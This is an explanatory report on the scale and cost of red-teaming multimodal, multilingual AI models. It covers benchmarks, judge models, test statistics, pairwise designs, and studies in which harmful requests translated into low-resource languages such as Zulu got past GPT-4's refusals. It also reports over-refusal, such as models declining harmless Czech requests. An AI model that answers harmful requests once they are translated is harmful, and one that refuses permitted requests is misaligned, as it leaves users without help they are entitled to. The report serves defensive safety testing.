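# The Red-Teaming and Testing Burden of Multimodal and Multilingual AI Models

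## Red-teaming and the models it is applied to

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, so that its developers learn of its weaknesses before anyone else does. A red-teamer might ask a chatbot for help with a fraud, reword the request when the chatbot declines, and record which wording got an answer. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

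Early chatbots accepted typed text, and their developers tested them mostly in English. Many current models also accept other modalities (input types), including images, audio and video, and a single model may work in dozens of languages. Each added modality or language gives users another way to make a harmful request, and developers have to find, grade and fix the resulting failures. Any company deciding which model to buy has reason to care how much work this takes and who has to do it.

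*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term "red-teaming" to Cold War military simulations in the United States, in which red stood for the enemy team and blue for the home team. Security professionals adopted the term for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. Its meaning narrowed along the way. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, for example, thousands of people tried to make eight language models misbehave, such as by revealing a fake credit card number, and they did so almost entirely by typing. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. CSET objects that this narrower meaning leaves out threats such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and that red-teaming is only one phase of testing.

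A red-teaming campaign usually starts by hand. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how subject experts define a threat, improvise ways to probe the model for it, and gradually standardise the inputs that work. A language model can then generate hundreds or thousands of variations. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a fully automated form, in which one model attacks a second and a third judges the target's answers. Red teaming finds vulnerabilities, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that red teams sometimes miss them.

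### Benchmarks and software tests

A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model and scores the answers so that people can compare the results, whereas a red-teamer adapts to what the model does. In practice the two overlap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies jailbreak techniques that red-teamers and researchers had already found to 264 fixed prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Across eight models, 11.08% of responses were unsafe with the unaltered prompts and 18.65% with the jailbreaks. Three of the eight had a lower rate of unsafe responses with the jailbreaks, possibly because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it contained. The benchmark covers only single typed messages. Its sister benchmark, AILuminate, uses no jailbreaks and has more than 24,000 prompts for each language it supports.

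A good benchmark score and a successful attack support different claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies the difference. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at either a worrying rate *a* or an acceptable rate *b*, and it answers *n* roughly independent prompts without harm. This result multiplies the odds that the model has the worrying rate by ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))ⁿ. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the factor is about 0.07, so the odds fall nearly fourteenfold. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77, which is barely evidence. A harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of producing it, and when the harm is rare, no realistic number of clean runs can rule out that capability. Benchmarks of ordinary size are therefore informative about common failures, but finding rare ones requires a deliberate search.

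Ordinary software is easier to test than a language model because testers know what a function should return and can check its output against that. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that conventional programs typically give the same output when the input and environment stay the same, while a language model can give several different and equally valid replies to one question, and its reply also depends on the conversation so far. Testing is harder still for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a tester has to accept a range of good behaviour and still catch the bad.

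*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends metamorphic testing when there is no known correct answer to check an output against. The tester changes an input systematically and checks whether the outputs have the expected relation. For example, paraphrasing a question should not change the answer. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models and found an average failure rate of 18% across 36 relations. When they checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand, only about 62% were real. Much multilingual safety testing uses the same idea, since a model that refuses a harmful request in English should also refuse a faithful translation of it.

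Repair differs too. A failed test in a conventional program leads the programmer to a particular piece of code. Terragni notes that in a language model the cause may lie somewhere among billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and there may be no line to correct.

### The terms of a test

Suppose a tester asks a bank's customer assistant, in spoken Korean, for another customer's home address. A test condition is one combination of the things testers vary, which here are the language (Korean), the input type (speech) and the risk (privacy). Typing the same question in Korean is a different test condition, and so is asking it aloud in Thai.

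A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, with its own cause. If the assistant gives out the address because its privacy training never included spoken requests, the same failure mode will probably appear in Thai and Spanish as well, so three failed test conditions can have a single cause. Red teams use the term routinely. Microsoft (2026), for example, maintains a catalogue of failure modes for AI agents and added seven categories after a year of red-teaming agents already in use.

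Testers mostly report their results as rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the refusal rate is the share that the model explicitly declines. If a model declines 70 of 100 harmful requests, answers 12 harmfully and gives garbled or irrelevant replies to the other 18, the attack success rate is 12% and the refusal rate is 70%. The two rates need not add up to 100%, and their sum may fall well short in a language that the model handles badly. A high refusal rate is not good in itself, because, as Maple and colleagues remark, a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

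Red-teaming needs a judge to decide which answers count as harmful. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the response for set phrases, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function *J* that takes a prompt and the model's response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. In the simplest case, the attack success rate is the average of *J* over all the attacks. Maple and colleagues used several judge models together and found that these models tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. The team had to leave one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the grading.

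Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues show how often published comparisons fail to meet one of these conditions. For example, an attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. A study that counts the best of ten tries will therefore report a far higher rate than a study that counts single tries, even with the same attack on the same model.

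A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs. In the bank's case, it might be a small classifier that blocks any reply containing another customer's address. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) presents a guardrail for Taiwanese Mandarin, based on the hypothesis that a filter needs to absorb local cultural knowledge early in its training and that later training on translated examples is not enough. A product with its guardrail switched on can behave quite differently from the bare model inside it, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which one the tester used.

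### How a model takes in images and sound

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector for each one. The model combines information from these vectors through successive layers, then produces a probability for every possible next token. The same calculation also works on vectors from sources other than text.

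Multimodal models convert images, sound and video into vectors that they can process together with text. In a common design, a separate neural network, the encoder, divides an image into small patches and produces a vector for each. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for text. If the image yields vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₘ and the typed question yields *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the language model receives them as a single sequence, *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ. For sound, the encoder works on short slices of the recording; for video, it works on a selection of frames, sometimes with the soundtrack. Developers train these parts on material such as captioned pictures and transcribed speech, so that the vectors from a photograph of a dog come to function in the model much as the word "dog" does. Some developers instead train a single network on several input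 types from the start, but these models also process one mixed sequence.

Testers have to consider that the same content can reach the model in different forms. A typed sentence and a photograph of that sentence mean the same to a person, but the model receives them as different sets of vectors. If its safety training used only typed sentences, the developer has to measure whether that training also works on the photograph. A guardrail that checks only typed text will miss the photograph. Products also differ in how they handle speech. Some transcribe the recording first and give the language model the transcript, including any errors, while others give it vectors from the sound itself, which also carry tone and accent. These two arrangements need separate tests.

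Developers have for some time added new tests when their models accept new types of input. Before releasing its Claude 3 models, which accept images and reply in text, Anthropic had staff and outside red-teamers check how well the models refused harmful text and image inputs.

### Many languages, and safety training in one

A language model needs no extra components to handle many languages. The developer trains one network, with one tokenizer, to predict the next token in a very large body of multilingual text. Because languages describe the same world and share much of their structure, the network comes to use partly the same internal patterns for a sentence and its translation, and a skill learned mainly from English can appear in Korean. However, the amount of available text varies greatly between languages. Models are usually weaker in low-resource languages, such as Javanese and Yoruba,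 which have little text or speech available for training.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely in a later stage of training. Developers collect harmful requests, pair them with the responses they want, and train the model on these pairs. They may also train it on comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the known material for this stage is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78.5%, were exclusively English. The count covers only datasets that researchers could survey, and large developers' private collections may differ.

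A collection that lists many languages can still have little material in any one of them. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

Part of the explanation is who does the red-teaming. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that most of its red-teaming took place in English and typically from the perspective of people in the United States. Another part is the effort required. A written prompt takes a minute to compose, but a spoken or visual one needs a recording or an image, and an example in Hausa needs one Hausa speaker to write it and another to check the response. Translating English prompts is quicker, but *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) argues that safety data has to be culturally authentic as well as multilingual.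 Its method turns a small set of English prompts into variants in 60 languages that are meant to fit each language's culture and grammar.

### What Microsoft found in a hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and published lessons from the team's work in January 2025. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the lessons came from 80 operations covering 100 products since 2021. Most of the team's experience was with finished products rather than bare models: apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's word for its AI assistants) 15%.

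The team concluded that new modalities such as vision and audio give attackers more routes into a system, and that red-teamers have to consider each of them. It also found fully manual testing impractical, so it built PyRIT, an open-source framework that automates parts of the work. These conclusions carry weight because they come from experienced practitioners, but the team did not separate how much of its workload grew because systems could do more and how much grew because Microsoft was making many more AI products.

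Red-teaming still needs people who know a language or a region, despite automation. Microsoft wrote in a later announcement, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, that many of the highest-risk failure modes call for subject expertise, multilingual context or regional understanding that no internal team can fully supply. The company has given unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents and is recruiting outside specialists to join its red-teaming directly.

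### The argument for a narrower model

Observations like these can support an argument that ends in advice to buyers. Here, a general model is one its developer built for many tasks, usually with many languages and several modalities. A specialised model is one restricted, by design or training, to a narrow task, subject, set of languages or set of input types.

1. Each added language or modality multiplies the number of test conditions.
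2. Safe behaviour that a model learned in one language or modality transfers only in part to the others.
3. Combinations of languages and modalities can fail where their parts do not.
4. Developers must check their graders, human or automatic, in each language and modality.
5. After every fix, developers must retest the model in all of its languages and modalities.
6. The burden of red-teaming therefore grows with the range of the model.
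7. A buyer who does not need the extra range should therefore choose a narrower model.

The first premise would matter little without premise 2, that a model can behave safely in typed English and unsafely elsewhere, because its developer could then test only typed English. Premise 3 is that a model can fail on a combination of language and input type even if it passes on each separately, as when it fails in spoken Korean but passes in typed Korean and spoken English. The developer therefore has to test every combination, rather than just every language in text and every input type in English. Twenty languages with four input types already make eighty combinations. Premises 4 and 5 concern the resources each test takes and the number of times the developer must run it.

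Premise 7 needs more support than the first six provide. They are mostly about the developer, which trains the model, while the advice is for the buyer, the company that builds the model into a product. Applying them to the buyer assumes that the buyer bears a good part of the burden and that the narrower model does the buyer's job about as well. The argument also depends on what "narrower" means. A model that handles only medical questions covers a narrow subject, but if it accepts photographs and voice messages in forty languages, premises 1 to 5 apply to it just as they do to a general model.

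## How many tests a model needs

An insurer might have an AI assistant that helps customers with claims. Customers can type a message, send a photo, record a voice message or combine these, and the assistant works in twelve languages. The insurer worries about ten categories of harm, including help with a fraudulent claim, the release of another customer's data and dangerous advice to an injured person.

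A message can contain text, a photo, voice or any combination of the three, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 input combinations, excluding the empty message. Even a photo sent alone has a language, because it shows a document such as a garage's bill. Twelve languages, seven input combinations and ten harm categories make 12 × 7 × 10 = 840 test conditions, compared with 10 for an assistant that accepted only typed English.

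New input types raise this number much faster than new languages do. A thirteenth language would add 70 conditions, an increase of about 8%. If the assistant also accepted video, the number of input combinations would rise from 7 to 15, and the total number of conditions would rise to 1,800. Each new input type slightly more than doubles the count if customers can combine it freely with the others.

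Each added language adds more test conditions when customers mix languages. Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in one message or utterance, as when a customer describes an accident in Korean but names the car parts in English. Twelve languages form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so there are 12 + 66 = 78 language settings, and the number of conditions rises to 78 × 7 × 10 = 5,460. This count excludes mixes of three or more languages.

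### The rule of three

One passed test in each condition would prove little, since a model that fails 1% of the time passes a single test 99% of the time. Suppose the true failure rate in some condition is *p* and the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests in a row show no failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough tests that a model with a 1% rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

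(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 tests without a failure. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and takes it from the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* After thirty operations without a complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is at most about 10%.

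At 300 tests per condition, the insurer needs 840 × 300 = 252,000 tests, compared with 3,000 for typed English. A target of 0.1% would require ten times as many. By the same calculation, no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the benchmark Kaur uses as an example, would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.57%.

These totals are minimums, because the rule applies only when no test fails. If one test fails, the tester needs about 473 tests in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the target, would still fail at least once in 300 tests about 26% of the time. The insurer could therefore expect failures in roughly 218 of its 840 conditions and would have to extend the testing there.

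The tests must also be independent, or nearly so. Three hundred rewordings of one request may all pass for the same reason, which would make them worth little more than one test. A guardrail can reduce the number of tests needed, because harm then reaches the customer only if both the model and the guardrail fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 bound that adds together the failure-free tests of components that would all have to fail for harm to occur. Under this bound, 150 failure-free tests of the model and 150 of the guardrail support the same 1% limit as 300 tests of one component, even if the two do not fail independently.

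The insurer needs the full grid only if it wants to make a separate claim about each condition. To bound the average failure rate, 300 tests sampled at random from real use are enough if none of them fail, however many conditions there are. But if all 840 conditions were equally common, the assistant could fail every time in eight of them and still have an average failure rate below 1%. Seven of those eight could cover everything that speakers of one language ask about injuries.

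### False alarms

Suppose the insurer updates its model and compares the old and new failure rates in each of its 840 conditions, using a statistical test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time. Even if the update changed nothing, the insurer should expect about 840 × 0.05 = 42 false alarms. For typed English alone, it should expect about 0.5. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and most of them require a person who knows a language other than English.

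Testers can require stronger evidence for each comparison. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect without more tests. The correction applies to the rule of three as well. To be 95% confident about all 840 conditions at once, the insurer needs (1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05/840, or 969 clean tests per condition and about 814,000 in total. Typed English would need 528 per condition, or 5,280 in total. With the correction, the full assistant needs about 154 times as many tests as the English one, up from 84 times.

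### Conditions and causes

The calculation so far has treated every condition as a separate source of failure. This is the greatest weakness of premise 1 as a measure of the burden, because one failure mode can appear in hundreds of conditions, and a tester who knew this could find it in any of them.

At one extreme, all conditions share the same failures. Anything that leads the assistant to help with fraud in typed English also does so in spoken Thai, and just as often. It then doesn't matter which conditions the insurer tests, and 3,000 tests (300 for each harm category) are enough for all twelve languages and seven input combinations. At the other extreme, failures are fully independent, so a result in typed Korean doesn't help predict the result in spoken Korean, and the insurer needs all 252,000 tests. That is 84 times as many tests for an assistant that handles the same languages and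 input combinations.

In an intermediate case, some failures come from the language and others from the input type, but none from the two together. The insurer could then test all twelve languages in typed text and the six other input combinations in English. That makes 18 × 10 = 180 conditions and 54,000 tests. This plan fails if there is an interaction, meaning a joint effect of two factors that differs from what their separate effects predict.

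Input types do interact, at least for ordinary errors. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about pictures. It degraded the picture (with blur, for example), the typed question (with typing errors, for example), or both, which gave 40 variants of each question with one input degraded and 400 with both. For two of the models, both from the Qwen family, the failure rate depended heavily on whether it was measured by question or by individual test. Of the questions that these models answered correctly in the original and in all 40 single-input variants, they got 26% to 29% wrong in at least one combined variant, but they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions.

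The failures also clustered in certain questions. Questions that failed in two or more combinations were about five times as common as they would have been if failures had occurred independently at one common rate. The results therefore fall between the two extremes, because testing the inputs separately was not enough, but some questions were much more likely to fail than others. The study covers wrong answers to harmless questions in models with at most 8 billion parameters, so its percentages are a poor guide to how larger models handle harmful requests. The later evidence on languages and input types is more relevant to where larger models fall between the extremes.

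### Covering every pair

Software testers have dealt with this kind of multiplication for decades. One method is pairwise testing, in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Such a set of tests is called a covering array. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a program that has to run on two operating systems, two brands of processor and two network protocols. There are eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests include every pair. The reduction grows quickly with the number of factors. A machine with 20 controls and ten settings for each has 10²⁰ combinations, but 180 tests cover every pair.

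The insurer has three factors: language, harm category and input combination. Number the languages 0 to 11, the harm categories 0 to 9 and the input combinations 0 to 6. For each language *l* and harm category *h*, test only one input combination, the remainder when *l* + *h* is divided by 7. The first four languages then look like this, with T for text, P for photo and V for voice:

| Language | Harm 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
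|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | P | V | TP | TV | PV | TPV | T | P | V |
| 1 | P | V | TP | TV | PV | TPV | T | P | V | TP |
| 2 | V | TP | TV | PV | TPV | T | P | V | TP | TV |
| 3 | TP | TV | PV | TPV | T | P | V | TP | TV | PV |

Each language has a row and each harm category has a column, so every language is tested once with every harm category. The seven input combinations run in order along each row of ten cells and down each column of twelve, so every language and every harm category is also tested with every input combination. The table has 120 cells, the fewest a pairwise design can have, because there are 120 pairs of language and harm category and each condition includes only one of them.

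At 300 tests per condition, the pairwise design takes 36,000 tests, one seventh as many as the full grid. The advantage increases if the insurer adds factors. If it also wanted to distinguish four kinds of customer, the full grid would grow to 3,360 conditions, while 120 conditions could still cover every pair.

An insurer that needs only average failure rates can run 30 tests in each of the 120 conditions, or 3,600 in total. Each language then gets 300 tests, each harm category 360 and each input combination at least 480. If the model passes them all, its average failure rate over the tested conditions is below 1% for each language, harm category and input combination. This takes only 600 more tests than the original plan for typed English.

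The design leaves 720 conditions untested. Suppose the assistant releases private data only when the request is in spoken Korean. The design might test Korean voice messages only for fraud and Korean privacy requests only with photos, and so miss the failure. A failure that requires one particular language, harm category and input combination has a one in seven chance of being tested. The choice of factors also matters, as Wan and Wang point out. If the insurer treated photo and voice as separate yes-or-no factors, a pairwise design would guarantee a test with both and a test of voice in Korean, but it would not guarantee a test with both in Korean.

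In ordinary software, such three-way failures are a minority. Kuhn and colleagues report studies in which pairwise testing could find 50% to 97% of faults. In one web server, a single value caused roughly 40% of the failures and a pair of values another 30%, and almost 90% involved three or fewer values. But one medical device failed only with a particular combination of dose, days elapsed, pump time and battery status. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors where testers need strong assurance. The insurer's assistant has only three factors, so the next step up from testing pairs is testing the full grid.

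It is much less clear that language models follow the same pattern. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that covering arrays rest on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors, and that they do not predict how a system will behave in untested combinations. Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing 25 of their 400 combined variants. For the Qwen models, pairwise arrays found 53% to 57% of the questions that failed in at least one of the 400 variants, compared with 43% to 44% for random choice and 65% to 68% for simply starting with the most heavily degraded inputs.

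### Ranking languages by risk

Testers can also decide that some languages deserve more effort than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, proposed this for tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief published in July, observes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Since no programme can test them all in depth, the brief suggests three tiers:

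- full coverage for high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources
- basic coverage for additional languages
- a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, together with targeted research.

The brief does not set a number of tests for each tier. The insurer might test its two busiest languages in all 70 conditions, four more in each input type on its own (30 conditions per language), and the other six only in typed text (10 conditions per language). That makes 140 + 120 + 60 = 320 conditions and 96,000 tests, which is more than the pairwise design but completely covers the languages that most customers use.

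Tiers are better suited to preventing accidental failures than deliberate misuse. The number of speakers is a reasonable guide to how often customers will run into a failure by accident, but someone who wants help with fraud can pick whichever language works, including one that few customers speak. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this and recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in tests of ordinary use. It also recommends that testers vary the cultural context and the speaker's fluency or expertise along with the language, and report results by language instead of as one overall score. These recommendations add to the testing work that tiers are meant to reduce.

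### Automated tools

Software can write and send most of these tests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft team's account of its work, describes PyRIT's collections of prompts, converters that put a prompt into another form, automated attack strategies, and scorers that can grade images and sound as well as text. Running many tests also lets the team estimate how often a failure occurs. Another open-source tool, garak, which NVIDIA developed, scans language models for vulnerabilities. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents it as a way for an ordinary company to test its own chatbot on hardware it already owns.

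These tools reduce the resources each test takes, but they do not change the rule of three. People must also still do some of the grading. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that judge models work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team turned to experts. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

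The team also saves effort by leaving out tests that a model is too limited to fail. Large models can often read text in encodings that small models cannot interpret, so testing a small model with harmful requests in such an encoding would probably waste resources. A small model may also know too little about weapons to need tests on them. In these cases, the number of worthwhile tests depends on how capable the model is rather than on how many languages and input types it accepts.

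Better attacks can reduce the number of tests more than faster attacks can. Kaur compares a fixed benchmark with a skilled campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A benchmark meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence. The campaign's success rates are illustrative, and a real red team would seldom know its own. A high attack success rate can also mislead, because an attack that breaks acceptable and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence about whether a model is unsafe.

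### Predicting untested conditions

If conditions share causes, results from some should help predict the rest. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a statistical model predicted whether responses would be safe or unsafe in a language missing from its data. It scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The data can also come from earlier models. Wan and Wang ranked their combined variants by how often each had made the other three models fail on different pictures, then tested the Qwen models in that order. The first 25 variants found about 80% of the questions that would fail under at least one variant, compared with 65% to 68% when the most degraded inputs came first. The first ten found about 70%, compared with 30%. A developer that has fully tested one version of its model can therefore test the next with far fewer variants,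 if the new version tends to fail on the same ones.

Much larger reductions are possible for ordinary benchmarks, which are used to compare models rather than to find rare failures. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that researchers cut the computing needed for one large set of language tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Other researchers reduced a 14,000-question benchmark to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. A failure that occurs once in a thousand tries has almost no effect on a ranking, so a short benchmark can rank models correctly and still miss it. The insurer therefore cannot use these methods to replace its 300 tests per condition.

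### What the tests cost

Suppose a judge model grades every answer, and native speakers check 5% of the grades because judge models make mistakes. At two minutes per check, the native speakers would spend 252,000 × 0.05 × 2 = 25,200 minutes, or 420 hours, on the full grid.

| Plan | Conditions | Tests | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 10 | 3,000 | 5 |
| Pairwise design | 120 | 36,000 | 60 |
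| Language tiers | 320 | 96,000 | 160 |
| Full grid | 840 | 252,000 | 420 |
| Full grid with two-language mixes | 5,460 | 1,638,000 | 2,730 |

The pairwise design needs five hours of checking in each language, the same as typed English needs in total. That comes to sixty hours for twelve languages, a small expense for a company able to build such an assistant. Finding twelve suitable people may be harder than paying them, especially if they also need specialist knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluating chemical or biological risks requires both native fluency and expertise in the subject.

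The cost of running the model depends mostly on whether it only answers or also carries out tasks. Suppose each test of the claims assistant is one exchange, with 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists prices for two older models: $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, and $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At these prices, all 252,000 tests would cost about $13,000 with Claude Opus 4.1 and about $80 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

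Agents are far more expensive to test because each task takes many steps. According to the same article, one public project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 per run. If the insurer's assistant also looked up policies, opened claims and arranged payments, and each test cost this much, the full grid would cost about $464,000, the pairwise design $66,000 and typed English $5,500. Running every test eight times to measure the agents' consistency would have raised the public project's bill to roughly $320,000. Shortening the tests also helps less with agents, since the article puts the reduction for agent benchmarks at 2 to 3.5 times.

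Other published figures vary widely with the tasks and the model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a software benchmark that includes images cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. In September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) paid $3.76 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting and $2.72 at the setting below. None of these are safety tests in many languages, and developers seldom publish what those cost, so the figures are a better guide to the price of a run than to the size of a red-teaming budget.

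Outside testers may run out of time before they run out of money. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and often share a single connection with capped use (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If the cap were ten requests a minute, the insurer's full grid would take seventeen and a half days and the pairwise design two and a half.

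## Safety across languages and cultures

Safety transfer is the degree to which safe behaviour learned in one language or modality holds in another. If transfer between languages were complete, the insurer could test far fewer of its 840 conditions.

Safety training transfers incompletely between languages because a model learns from text in many languages but learns to refuse mostly from English examples. It may be able to explain in Zulu how to forge a document without having been trained on a single refusal in Zulu. Researchers call this mismatched generalization, meaning that a model's abilities extend to inputs its safety training does not cover.

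Some refusal behavior transfers between languages because the model uses some of the same internal patterns for them. If a harmful request in Zulu produces nearly the same pattern as its English original, the model will probably refuse both. If the patterns are only roughly similar, the match may be close enough for the model to understand and answer the request, but not close enough to trigger a refusal.

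### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, demonstrated the problem on OpenAI's leading model at the time. They translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back into English. They labelled each answer by hand as harmful, refused or unclear. The attack success rate was below 1% in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. In the eight languages with more available text, such as Italian and Thai, it never exceeded 15%.

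The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. It also gives some idea of whether the same requests work in each language. The combined rate would have been 53% if every request that worked in the other three languages had also worked in Zulu, and about 84% if success in each language had been independent of success in the others. The actual figure is much closer to 84%. A tester who tried only Zulu would have missed about a third of the requests that worked in at least one of the four languages.

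GPT-4 gave unclear answers to about two thirds of the requests in Hmong and Guarani, often just naming the language or translating the request into English. Attacks in these languages succeeded less often than attacks in Zulu, but GPT-4 refused only 5% of the requests in Hmong and 18% in Guarani.

Two benchmarks from the same period are still widely used. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the English requests, but when an attacker could try several languages, ChatGPT gave at least one unsafe answer to 45% of the requests and GPT-4 to 27%. XSafety is larger, with 2,800 test items in each of ten widely spoken languages. According to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), tests with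 it also found significant safety gaps outside English.

### What later tests found

Simple translation appears to work less often on newer models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 tries (9.3%) in the other languages. By the rule of three, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, which is still well below 9.3%. The paper contrasts its result with the 79% for GPT-4. GPT-4's rates for single languages, 16% to 53%, are a fairer comparison, though they also come from a different model and different requests.

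Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and found single translated requests ineffective. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on a ten-language exercise by several governments, which found safeguards only slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

The gap is wider in some tests of models that use tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) recorded how often ten models called a tool in response to harmful requests. For one category of 18 requests, the models called a tool 32% of the time in English and 75% on average in four low-resource languages. A tool call means the model started work on the request instead of declining it, though it has not yet given a harmful answer.

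Models also refuse harmless requests at different rates in different languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested three open models, including Olmo and Apertus, on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Olmo wrongly refused 10% of them in English and 48% in Czech, while Apertus refused 21% in English and 6% in Danish. A developer that tested only harmful requests could mistake Olmo's general reluctance in Czech for good safety transfer.

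### Two studies with opposite results

Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models are less safe outside English. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For requests that a model had answered safely in English, Migone measured how often it answered the translations unsafely. This bypass rate, averaged over languages, ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

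Zhang and colleagues at Stanford tested 16 models from five developers at up to four randomness settings each, making 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses in total. English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations. For example, xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

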